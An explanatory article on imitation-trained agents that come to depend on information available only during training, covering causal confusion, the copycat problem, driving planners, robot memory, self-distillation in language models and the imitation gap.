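# Imitation-trained agents that depend on information they will not have at test time

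## What does it mean to depend on information that will be missing?

In imitation learning, a machine learns to do a task from recorded examples of a demonstrator, which may be a person or another system, doing it. The demonstrator often has information that the learner will not have later, such as an answer key or a simulator's exact record of where every car on the road is. This is often harmless, but sometimes the learner acts as if it had the extra information and fails when it has to work without it.

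*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a language model trained on reasoning problems. The model attempted each problem unaided. A second copy of the model, with a worked solution in its prompt, then computed how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or piece of a word) of the attempt, and training moved the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. After training, the model was given a question about whether a sample average lay within a dollar of the population average. Its input contained no solution, but it assumed nine prices because "the reference solution" used nine values, and then doubted its own arithmetic because "the reference solution says 'No'".

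The wording probably comes from the informed copy's prompt. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) prints a version of this prompt that *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) treats as standard. This version introduces the worked solution with "Here is a reference solution to this problem" and includes an instruction not to copy or paraphrase it. None of this text was in the learner's input, so the learner can only have picked up the habit from the tokens that the informed copy favoured. In the narrow sense, leakage is output that refers to absent information or takes it for granted. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of these training methods, uses the word more widely, for any shortcut that the learner acquires in training but that will be unavailable at test time.

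### The working vocabulary

A demonstration is a step-by-step record of what the demonstrator observed and did. A policy is a learned rule that maps an observation, such as a camera image or the text so far, to an action, such as a joint movement or the next token. Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to get a policy from demonstrations. It uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. Fine-tuning a language model on written solutions is also behaviour cloning, with each token as an action.

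Offline loss is the learner's prediction error on demonstrations kept out of training, measured without the learner taking any actions. In a closed-loop test, the learner acts, and each action changes what it observes next. Offline loss can therefore be a poor predictor of closed-loop performance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other embodied systems, gives the usual reason: a slightly misaligned grasp puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, and from there its errors can grow. Missing information is another reason, because held-out demonstrations normally come from the same sessions as the training demonstrations and contain the same extra information. A learner that depends on this information can do very well offline, even though it won't have the information at test time.

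On-policy training means training on situations that the learner's own actions produced. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) explains that in DAgger (Data Aggregation), a well-known version from robotics, the demonstrator specifies what to do in states that its own actions would never have reached. This works well against errors that build on one another, but it does not necessarily solve the problem of missing information, since the model that appealed to a non-existent solution had trained on its own attempts throughout.

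Two quantities from information theory turn up repeatedly in the literature. The first, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how badly one probability distribution $Q$ stands in for another, $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree exactly, and it grows when $Q$ gives little probability to things that $P$ makes likely. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally gives a different number. In imitation, $P$ is usually the demonstrator's distribution over actions and $Q$ the learner's. Conditional mutual information, written $I(A;R\mid X)$, measures how much knowing $R$ helps to predict $A$ for somebody who already knows $X$. If $R$ is the answer key, $X$ the question and $A$ the demonstrator's next action, it measures how much the key shaped what the demonstrator did.

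Suppose a question has the answer yes or no, the learner has no means of deciding it, and the key reads "yes" half the time. A demonstrator with the key always writes the right answer. The learner can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half. Its KL divergence from the demonstrator is then $\log_2 2$, or one bit, on every such question, and the mutual information between the key and the demonstrator's answer is also one bit. Training has nothing left to remove. Yang and colleagues proved a general version of this for their own setting:

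$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}^{*}+I(Y_t;R\mid X,Y_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss against the informed copy. $\mathcal{L}^{*}$ is the loss against an average of that copy's behaviour over all the solutions it might have had in its prompt, and the learner can reduce it. The last term is the mutual information between the solution $R$ and the next token $Y_t$, given the question and the text so far. It does not depend on the learner's parameters, so a bigger learner or a longer run does not change it. A strong enough learner could in principle work out the answer to a mathematics problem, because the answer follows from the problem. But Yang and colleagues argue that the learner still cannot know which solution the informed copy had, because many different solutions fit one question.

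### Did the learner ever have the hint?

Auxiliary information is anything available while people make demonstrations, or while the learner trains on them, that the learner lacks at test time. How the learner fails depends most on whether this information was ever part of its own input.

The learner trains on the observation $x$ together with a hint $h$, and afterwards has to act on $x$ alone. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. Two simulated arms learned to pick up a red cube and pass it from one gripper to the other, and in every demonstration six irrelevant cubes of fixed colour and position were also in the camera's view. With those cubes present, the arms completed the transfer in 89% of trials. Removing them, which if anything made the scene simpler, reduced the figure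 to 23%. The arms still touched the red cube in 87% of trials, so most of the loss came later, in lifting it and handing it over. The learned policy had come to depend on the extra cubes because they were always there, even though they gave no information about where the red one was. In the standard example from driving, where a network learned to brake when the brake light on its own dashboard came on, the signal was much more informative. The missing information can also be the input from a whole sensor. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the leading robot imitation methods all assume that every type of input from training will still be available in use.

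In language models, the visible hint is usually a few lines of text. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a hint to mathematics questions that their model kept getting wrong, let it try again, and updated it on the hinted attempts. As with the cubes, the hint is present in training but missing at test time, when the model gets only the question. The training is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward, so strictly speaking the model imitates only its own earlier successes.

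Privileged information is further information $r$ that the demonstrator acts on in addition to $x$, while the learner has only $x$, both in training and afterwards. Driving research routinely uses demonstrators of this kind. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used expert program for the CARLA driving simulator. The program reads the true position and speed of nearby road users straight from the simulator and brakes for some that the learner's cameras cannot detect. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote it to ignore what the learner could not observe and to drive more cautiously where perception is hard, then collected the same amount of data and trained the same learner. The learner's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes, although the expert drove no better. On a benchmark of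 short routes, the gain was only 1.4 points. The rewrite changed both the expert's caution and its field of view, so these figures do not show how much each change contributed.

The language-model counterpart goes back at least to *STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). When their model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and had it write a justification. One question asked where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct, and the model's justification reads like ordinary reasoning towards that answer. They then removed the mark and trained the model on the question and justification as if it had reached the answer unaided. The demonstrator here is the learner itself at an earlier point, when it could see the answer. Deliberative alignment, a form of safety training, is similar. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty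 Remains* (2026) describes it, a teacher model reasons with written safety policies in its prompt, and the designers discard the policies before the learner trains on that reasoning.

A learner that relied on a visible hint during training gets a new kind of input when it is deployed without the hint, and putting the hint back should restore its performance. If a learner instead copied a demonstrator that had privileged information, its own input never included that information, so deployment brings no such change and there is no hint to put back. Any fault in its behaviour was already present during training.

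The model that invoked a reference solution belongs with the privileged cases, even though its output reads as if it once had the solution and then lost it. Self-distillation blurs the line a little, since the same network is both the informed teacher and the uninformed learner. Yang and colleagues updated the network only in its role as the learner. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, simultaneously train one set of weights to act with and without the extra information, so their model's training includes some of both conditions.

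### Why anybody supplies it

Collecting demonstrations from a program with access to a simulator's internals takes less money and time than recording human drivers, partly because the program can run all night. Weihs and colleagues note that designers in robot navigation often use a shortest-path algorithm that has the map. Such a program gives a consistent answer at every step, and nobody has to solve the hard problem of perception to build it.

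The other motive is to produce successes on tasks where the model would otherwise have none. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that a four-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half of the problems in a standard mathematics training set at least once in 32 attempts each. A common form of reinforcement learning reinforces the attempts that beat their group's average. If every attempt at a problem fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Including a partial solution in the prompt can produce the first success. Zelikman and colleagues' self-training loop likewise stalled on questions the model could not yet answer, and it progressed again once they supplied the answers.

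Penaloza and colleagues add a commercial reason. Companies with the strongest models often reveal the models' actions but hide their reasoning. A smaller model can't imitate the hidden reasoning, but it can still use the actions as a hint during training.

### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "privileged information" predates all of these systems. Vapnik and Vashist (2009) introduced it in *A new learning paradigm*, replacing "hidden information", the term Vapnik had used in a 2006 afterword. They objected that the standard theory of machine learning gave the teacher almost no role. A human teacher offers explanations, comments and comparisons along with the right answers. They wanted a learner that could use this extra information during training without needing it afterward.

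Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) set out the problem in *Learning Using Privileged Information*. Ordinary training data are pairs $(x, y)$, an example and its label. Their training data are triplets $(x, x^{*}, y)$, where $x^{*}$ is extra information from a teacher, but the learned rule must still predict $y$ from $x$ alone. In one of their examples, $x$ is the image of a biopsy, $y$ is whether it shows cancer, and $x^{*}$ is the pathologist's written report. Surgeons who need a quick decision during an operation cannot wait for the report, but reports from past cases can help train the rule.

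A teacher's explanations could greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. When no available rule fits the examples perfectly, the guaranteed bound on error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. If a teacher could reveal how far each example departs from the best rule, the bound would shrink in proportion to the number itself. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference as needing 320 examples instead of 100,000. They concede that no real teacher knows those departures, so this figure is an upper limit on how much explanations could help. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) later connected the idea with distillation, in which a student model is trained to match the outputs of a previously trained teacher model.

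The theory does not carry over to imitation unchanged. A pathologist's report helps the learner find the rule, but it does not change the label, which is whether the biopsy is cancerous. In imitation, the label is the demonstrator's action, which depends on what the demonstrator knew. When the expert driver brakes for somebody the cameras cannot pick up, the learner is supposed to reproduce an action that depends on privileged information.

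### Using it and depending on it

Using extra information in training is therefore not a fault. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu et al., 2025) formally defines the aim as finding the best policy among those that use only the agent's own past observations and actions, even though the agent may consult the hidden state freely during training. Spurious dependence is the failure to learn such a policy. The agent's behaviour fits the demonstrations only because of the auxiliary information, and it goes wrong when that information is missing.

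*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) shows that information available only in training can either hurt or help. In one task, a robot arm learned from people picking up a coffee cup that always had a bowl beside it. Under existing training methods, the arm could learn to go to the place beside the bowl, and then it could not make coffee once the bowl was gone. To prevent this, people attached physical markers to the objects that mattered and described in words what they were attending to. The training algorithm used these cues to filter the camera images, and the finished robot needs neither markers nor descriptions. The markers were absent after training, just as the bowl was, but they had directed the learner to the cup, which would still be there.

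With text the distinction can be a matter of wording. Xia and colleagues compare two hints for a problem that requires factoring an expression. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a move that the model might have found for itself. A hint that writes out the factors does the decisive step for it. To tell such hints apart they define hint reliance, for an attempt $\tau$ at a question $q$ with hint $h$, as

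$$\rho=\log \pi(\tau\mid q+h)-\log \pi(\tau\mid q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model produces the attempt. A value near zero means that the model could almost as easily have written the same solution without the hint. Xia and colleagues also prove that the success rate without the hint is at least the hinted success rate multiplied by $e^{-\rho_c}$, where $\rho_c$ is the average reliance of the correct attempts. With a hinted success rate of 50%, a reliance of 1 guarantees about 18% without the hint, and a reliance of 5 guarantees about a third of one percent.

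Reliance adds up over every token of a solution, so for long solutions the guarantee can easily become too weak to be useful. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide the total reliance by the length of the attempt. This makes hints easier to compare, but the proof no longer applies to the resulting number. A low score is still a good sign, but finding out whether the model can manage without the hint requires testing it on the question alone.

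## Why does a learner that sees a hint come to rely on it?

Behaviour cloning scores a policy only on how well it predicts the demonstrator's actions from its inputs. The score does not distinguish inputs that caused an action from those that merely accompany it. If a side effect of braking predicts braking better than the view of the road does, a policy that uses the side effect will score better.

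The dashboard brake light example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). The network receives images of both the road and the light, but it brakes only for the light and drives badly. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked out drives well, despite having less information. The first network fails because it misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions, which de Haan and colleagues call causal misidentification.

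### Braking by the dashboard light

Suppose the demonstrations contain 1,000 frames and the expert brakes in 100 of them. A policy can predict the expert's action in 95% of frames from the road view alone, and in all of them from the light.

| Policy | Correct on demonstrations, including held-out ones | Correct with the light always off | Braking frames caught with the light off |
|---|---|---|---|
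| Brake when the light is on | 100% | 90% | 0 of 100 |
| Brake when the road view calls for it | 95% | 95% | at least 50 of 100 |
| Never brake | 90% | 90% | 0 of 100 |

The light-reading policy scores five points higher offline. Training also does not push the network to keep the road view as a backup. The light completely determines the expert's action, so the conditional mutual information $I(\text{action};\text{road}\mid\text{light})$ is zero. Once the network has fitted the light, its errors are near zero, so training has little left to correct.

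A policy that relies on the brake light goes wrong only when it should brake and the light is off. Held-out frames never show this situation, because they come from the same car with the same wiring, so the light is on whenever the expert brakes. Ten times as many frames would show the same pattern.

When the policy drives, the dashboard light comes on only if the policy brakes, and the policy brakes only if the light is on. If the light starts off, the policy never brakes. It still matches the expert in 90% of frames, but only because the expert doesn't brake in those frames.

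One might hope that a missing signal would at least make the policy hesitate. But a network receives a number for every input, and "off" is a number it has seen 900 times, always with an expert who was not braking. A toy version of the fitted policy, with $\ell=1$ for a lit light and $\ell=0$ for an unlit one, could be

$$P(\text{brake})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,5-10\ell}}$$

This gives a 99.3% chance of braking with the light on and 0.7% with it off. If "off" meant "unknown", the sensible prediction without looking at the road would be the base rate, 10%. The policy could learn that meaning only from frames where somebody had disconnected the light and the expert sometimes braked anyway. An unlit light is the most common input in the data, but its combination with a pedestrian in the road is new, and the network was never trained to react to that combination.

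If a hint was present in every demonstration, as the six irrelevant cubes were in the robot-arm experiment, the policy has not learned any response to the hint's absence. When the hint is missing, the policy's behavior depends on whatever the fitted network computes from the remaining input.

Dai and colleagues show why with a linear policy. Stack the inputs from all the demonstrations into a matrix $M$, and let $W^{*}$ be the weights that produce the expert's actions, $U=MW^{*}$. If some inputs are redundant, there is a non-zero matrix $V$ with $MV=0$, and then

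$$M(W^{*}+V)=MW^{*}=U$$

The weights $W^{*}+V$ fit every demonstration as well as the right ones do. Suppose two inputs were always equal during training and the expert's action equals the first. Weights of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,-2)$ all fit perfectly, but if the second input is set to zero, the three policies output the right action, zero, and three times the right action. More demonstrations of the same kind would not determine which weights are right. The proof needs exact linear dependence between inputs, although Dai and colleagues say that any correlation is enough. If the inputs were only strongly correlated, enough data would determine the weights of a linear policy.

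Data in which the relationship changes would settle them in the exact case. In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) split each observation into the causes of the expert's action, which work the same way in every environment, and "noise" that may be correlated with the action in one environment but not in another. Their method needs recordings from several environments that differ in the noise but not in the causes. For the car, that might mean including some trips with a broken dashboard bulb. The method also assumes that the recordings contain everything that affected the expert, which is not true when the expert has privileged information.

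### Where the correlation comes from

In the causal graph that de Haan and colleagues draw, the previous state and action, together written $Z^t$, influence every part of the current state $X^t$. Only some parts of $X^t$, such as the road view but not the dashboard light, influence the expert's current action $A^t$. The light still predicts braking well without causing it, because both depend on $Z^t$. A driver who was braking a moment ago has usually turned on the light and usually still has a reason to brake.

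When a policy runs, its inputs result from its own past actions instead of the expert's, so it needs to learn how the expert would respond if something other than the expert's own behaviour set the input. Causal notation marks this case with a "do". In the worked example, $P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})$ is 1. But if an experimenter switched the light on at random moments, the expert would ignore it and still brake in 10% of frames, so $P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=0.1$. Behaviour cloning estimates the first quantity. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, estimating the second correctly for all inputs requires the correct causal graph.

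A cleverer statistical analysis of the recordings did not recover the graph on MountainCar, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. They added the previous action to the car's state and measured how many bits of information each variable carried about the expert's next action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action carried 0.654, more than the first cause. A common test for causation measures what each variable still adds once the past is known. All three added less than 0.03 bits, with the previous action highest, so the test would identify none of them as a cause. The test fails because the past state and action fully determine the car's current state, so the current state adds no information. Their remedy therefore involves acting in the environment or asking the expert new questions.

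### More information, lower loss, worse play

Their main experiments used the same previous-action variable. Besides MountainCar, they tested Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version of each task, the learner could see the expert's previous action, which the games showed as a small white digit in the corner of the screen. In the "original" version, they left the digit out of the games and replaced the previous action with random noise in the two control tasks. The networks for both versions had the same design and trained on the same demonstrations.

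Every policy reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, policies trained on the original version approached the expert's reward, but the confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the original policy but earned a lower reward, so choosing between them by validation loss would have selected the worse one.

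Only the indicator differed in these experiments, so adding it caused the drop. Because the researchers added it themselves, the experiments don't show how often such an indicator appears without being put there deliberately. For evidence on that, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and co-authors, who trained driving policies in the video game GTA V from overhead images. One policy also received the car's recent path.

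| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the data. (Strictly defined, it can't be below 1, so these figures are presumably on a logarithmic scale.) The policy with history predicted the expert better, but drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. The collision counts vary widely, but all three driving measures were worse with history. This is strong evidence that history can hurt. De Haan and colleagues also call it strong evidence that causal misidentification is common in realistic settings, but the comparison doesn't identify what in the history made the driving worse, and a car's recent path contains a good deal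 of information besides its last action.

### Copying the last action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed a specific cause, which they call the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to repeat the expert's last action. Suppose an expert driver waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. The recorded actions are a run of braking followed by a run of throttle, so a policy that repeats the expert's last action is wrong only in the frame where the light changes. When that policy drives the car, it repeats its own braking and stays at the green light forever.

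In the dashboard example, suppose the 100 braking frames come in five stretches of 20. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only on the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, ten frames in all, so it scores 99%. Even a brake light that lagged by a frame would therefore give higher accuracy than the road view, which gives 95%.

Wen and colleagues expect the problem when two conditions hold: the expert's actions change slowly, and the learner can work out past actions from what it observes. The second is easy to meet by accident. Two consecutive camera frames reveal whether the car is moving, and *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that learners commonly recover past actions from observations even when nobody supplies the actions as an input. The same work treats "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" as names that different groups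 gave to one difficulty. (Inertia refers to driving policies that see their own speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped.)

A copied action is an unusual case of auxiliary information because the learner still receives that input at test time. During the demonstrations, the input recorded the decision of an expert who could see the traffic light, but at test time it records the learner's own decision.

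Wen and colleagues tested for copying directly by training policies on two-frame histories in six simulated movement tasks. They then fitted a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the cloned policies were more predictable than the experts they imitated. The network's error in predicting the clones was about a third of its error in predicting the expert for Half-Cheetah, a running robot, and about a fortieth for a humanoid. Some Half-Cheetah policies never started to move. A walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the previous movement when it should have bent. Across the tasks, the more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the less reward it earned.

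That last correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a robot that has fallen over or never started is easy to predict regardless of why it failed. The falling knee is more persuasive because the repetition came before the fall.

In the copycat problem, an agent has low loss on both training and held-out data but does badly when tested in the environment, as *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) stresses. In the paper's driving example, the expert brakes on seeing a pedestrian, while the copycat brakes late or not at all. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because an overfitted model does well on its training data but badly on held-out data from the same source.

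### Recent driving systems

Modern driving planners usually receive the car's "ego status", meaning its speed, acceleration and similar readings. These give much the same hint as the dashboard light, because a car that is already slowing down has a driver who has decided to brake. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the reliance on this hint to common designs that pass the ego status straight to the planning module, which can then skip the harder work of interpreting the scene. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports earlier work by Li and co-authors, who found that removing the camera input barely changes the usual offline scores on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives.

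NAVSIM is one of the newer benchmarks meant to fix this. It gives the planner a single recorded moment and scores the four-second path it proposes for safety, progress and comfort. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the current camera images with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. These features describe the road layout but not the current traffic. The planner scored 91.1 with them, 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither.

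Löwens and colleagues found that in most cases where the camera-less planner stopped correctly at a crosswalk or a red light, the car's initial speed and acceleration already showed braking, because the human driver had reacted before the test began. The planner also drove more cautiously in general, which avoids many collisions within four seconds. The substitution lowered performance far more on Bench2Drive, where the planner drives long routes in closed loop and the starting speed doesn't reveal how to drive them. These results show that a planner can do well on NAVSIM without cameras, but a planner that has cameras may still use them.

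Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path, appears to underuse its camera images. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle. The model had detected the obstacle, since a simple classifier reading its internal visual representation could almost perfectly separate these scenes from otherwise identical scenes without it. But the planned speed mostly followed the car's recent speed. On recorded drives, removing the motion history shifted the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

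Some of that shift may be a reaction to an unfamiliar blank, as explained above, but other evidence also suggests reliance on the hint. In another simulated test, Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of the model's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by 0.41 metres. They don't trace the habit to training, but they point out that recorded driving would rarely correct it, because human drivers seldom let themselves get into a position where they have to brake for a stationary obstacle.

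Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, weakened the correlation between a car's past motion and its destination. They kept the first second of motion from recorded traffic scenes but added new destinations, such as a left turn where the real driver had gone straight. In closed loop, an imitation-trained planner reached its destination in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the enlarged set. Much of the drop came from the test's setup, in which the planner followed its most probable path whatever the destination. When they let it use whichever of its six candidate paths ended nearest the goal, its success rate on the enlarged set was 31%. The remaining gap is consistent with the planner copying its past motion, but turns and lane changes are also harder than driving straight.

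### Robots that remember

Some tasks require a robot to use history. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, gave real two-armed robots four such tasks, including searching drawers for a key and putting exactly two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl. Policies that saw only the present succeeded in 14.4% of trials on average, and policies with a plain history of past images succeeded in 12.8%. History helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two. On the marshmallow task, it cut success from 40% to 25%, and the robot sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and made the motion of dropping marshmallows.

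One explanation, which covers more than copying, is that demonstrations include only a small fraction of possible histories, because the number of histories grows exponentially with length. A robot's first fumbled grasp therefore produces a history unlike any in the data. In a simulated task where the robot enters a password on buttons, researchers trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which is what it needed to remember. Its reports became more accurate on held-out demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and task success fell from 56% to 19%. So even when a network learns to report the right information, it can rely on cues that hold only in expert demonstrations.

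Two changes reduced the damage. Policies that predicted 50 future actions at a time kept better track of the task than those that predicted ten, perhaps because repeating the last action is a poor prediction of the next 50. On one task, swapping mugs at a coffee machine, policies given plain history did as well, with enough extra demonstrations, as the method that Sobol Mark and colleagues propose, which keeps only a few key moments.

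*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where more data can't help. A small module learns to correct a large, fixed robot policy from moments when a human operator takes over. Its training target is the operator's action minus the large policy's action. If the module also receives the large policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, which leaves it to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a handful of examples. On a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the robot succeeded 57.5% of the time with no correction, 40% with a module that received the large policy's action, and 95% with one that received only the size of the proposed movement. Nothing is missing at test time here, so this case is related to the brake light example but isn't another instance of it. In both, removing an informative input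 improved performance.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies on unlimited data. They wrote scripts that move a simulated arm in a human-like way and generated new demonstrations throughout training. Policies with history predicted the demonstrations better than policies without it but could still perform worse, which rules out overfitting as the cause. This doesn't contradict the mug result, because unlimited demonstrations from the same script may not include the histories that a learner's own mistakes produce.

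Park and Levine leave two explanations open. The policy may be repeating its last action, or a larger input may create more ways for a situation to be unfamiliar. One way to start separating the two would be to measure how predictable these policies' actions are from their own past actions, as Wen and colleagues did.

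## What does a learner copy when only the demonstrator had the information?

The brake light misled the driving network because it was in the network's input. When only the demonstrator has the extra information, it cannot mislead the learner in this way, but the training data look inconsistent because the same observation is paired with different actions in different demonstrations, and nothing in the learner's input explains why. Weihs and colleagues proved that the best possible copy then averages the demonstrator's behaviour over everything the learner cannot observe. The imitation gap is the difference between this copy and the demonstrator.

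### The best copy is an average

Let $o$ be the learner's observation, including anything it remembers, and $r$ the privileged information. The expert takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_E(a\mid o,r)$, and $P(r\mid o)$ is how often $r$ accompanies $o$ in the training data. Among all policies that depend only on $o$, the one with the lowest cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for behaviour cloning) is

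$$\bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_r P(r\mid o)\,\pi_E(a\mid o,r)$$

The proof is short. A learner with policy $\pi$ has to give the same probabilities every time it sees $o$, so its average loss over all the situations that look like $o$ is

$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid o)\log \pi(a\mid o)$$

The expert's policy appears here only through its average. By a standard result called Gibbs' inequality, the sum is smallest when $\pi=\bar\pi$.

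More demonstrations give the learner a better estimate of $\bar\pi$, but $\bar\pi$ isn't the expert's policy. A larger network likewise only brings the learner closer to $\bar\pi$. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) proved in *PAST*, a paper on self-distillation, that restricting the learner to a smaller family of policies changes how closely it can approach $\bar\pi$ but leaves $\bar\pi$ as its target.

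One apparent exception is a large network that recognises individual recordings, say by the clouds in a camera image, and memorises what the expert did in each. Its training loss can fall below that of $\bar\pi$, but the memorised actions don't help in a new recording.

The formula averages probabilities. A policy trained on squared error to output a single steering angle learns the average angle instead. If the expert passes a tree sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, for reasons the learner can't see, the average angle may point at the tree.

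### Three risky doors and a safe one

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the gap with a room that has four doors. Door 1 has a combination lock whose code never changes. Opening it earns 1, and entering a wrong code earns 0. The other three doors open without a code. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, leads to a reward of 2, and each of the other two leads to a penalty of 2. The expert knows which door is good and goes straight to it.

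The learner sees the same four doors every time. In the demonstrations, the expert opens doors 2, 3 and 4 about a third of the time each and never touches door 1, so the averaged policy picks one of the three risky doors at random. Its expected return is

$$\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac23\cdot(-2)=-\tfrac23$$

| Policy | What it does | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Informed expert | Opens the good door | 2 |
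| Best policy without the information | Enters the code at door 1 | 1 |
| Agent that never finds the code | Enters wrong codes at door 1 | 0 |
| Best copy of the expert | Opens door 2, 3 or 4 at random | −2/3 |

With $N$ doors in total, the copy's average reward is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$. This is −1 with five doors and approaches −2 as the number of doors grows, although the safe door still gives a reward of 1.

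A learner that copies the expert does worse than an agent that only ever enters wrong codes. The expert's choice was the best one for someone who knew where the reward was. But an expert who knows the good door has no reason to choose the safe one, so no number of demonstrations will show the learner what it should do.

Trained networks scored close to the calculation. Imitation scored −0.59, slightly above −2/3, probably because the reported scores are for the best of ten randomly chosen training configurations. Reinforcement learning without an expert scored 0. The code has ten digits with three possible values each, or 59,049 combinations, so an agent that guesses will almost never see the reward. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning scored −0.17. An agent that starts from the imitation policy has to unlearn opening risky doors before it can look for the code. Only ADVISOR,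 the paper's own method, reached 1. It relies on rewards where the learner can't reproduce the expert.

Averaging can also make the learner do worse than its own information allows. Suppose door 2 is the good one in 80% of episodes and doors 3 and 4 in 10% each. Always opening door 2 would earn 1.2 on average, which beats the safe door. The copy opens door 2 only 80% of the time and earns 0.64 on average. Making the copy always take its most probable action would fix this case. If the three doors were equally likely, the same change would only make the copy open one of them every time, and the average return would still be −2/3.

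### Actions that an informed expert never needs

An agent without the information can often get it with a little extra effort. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end and can see only a short distance. It should walk toward one end and turn back if it sees that the goal isn't there. If the corridor extends ten cells each way and the agent sees one cell ahead, this takes 19 steps on average.

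The expert knows where the goal is, so it goes left in half of the episodes and right in the other half. If the training data cover the corridor evenly, the copy steps left or right at random until it can see an end. On average, it takes 81 steps to see an end and ten more to reach the goal.

In experiments with a two-dimensional version, learners did almost as well as possible when the expert could see exactly as far as they could. Their results fell sharply when the expert could see even a little farther, but the largest differences in view did not always give the worst results.

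In a third task, the learner had to cross a dark grid with ten walls, and one of its actions switched on the lights for the rest of the episode. The expert computed the shortest path from a map and never used the switch. Imitation scored 0.96 out of 1 on a grid of the same size with the lights already on, but 0.11 when the learner had to turn them on itself, even though that single extra action would have made the two tasks nearly identical.

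In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) compared several training methods on tasks with similar gaps. In Corners, an agent starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and must reach one of the four corners, but only the teacher knows which. In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a field of obstacles. The teacher sees every neighbouring cell, while the learner sees only the three cells in front of it and must turn to see others. In CollectHealth, the teacher knows the positions of five boxes in a room, but the learner must find them with a camera.

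| Success rate | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Reinforcement learning from the learner's own view | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Behaviour cloning, learner given the teacher's observations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

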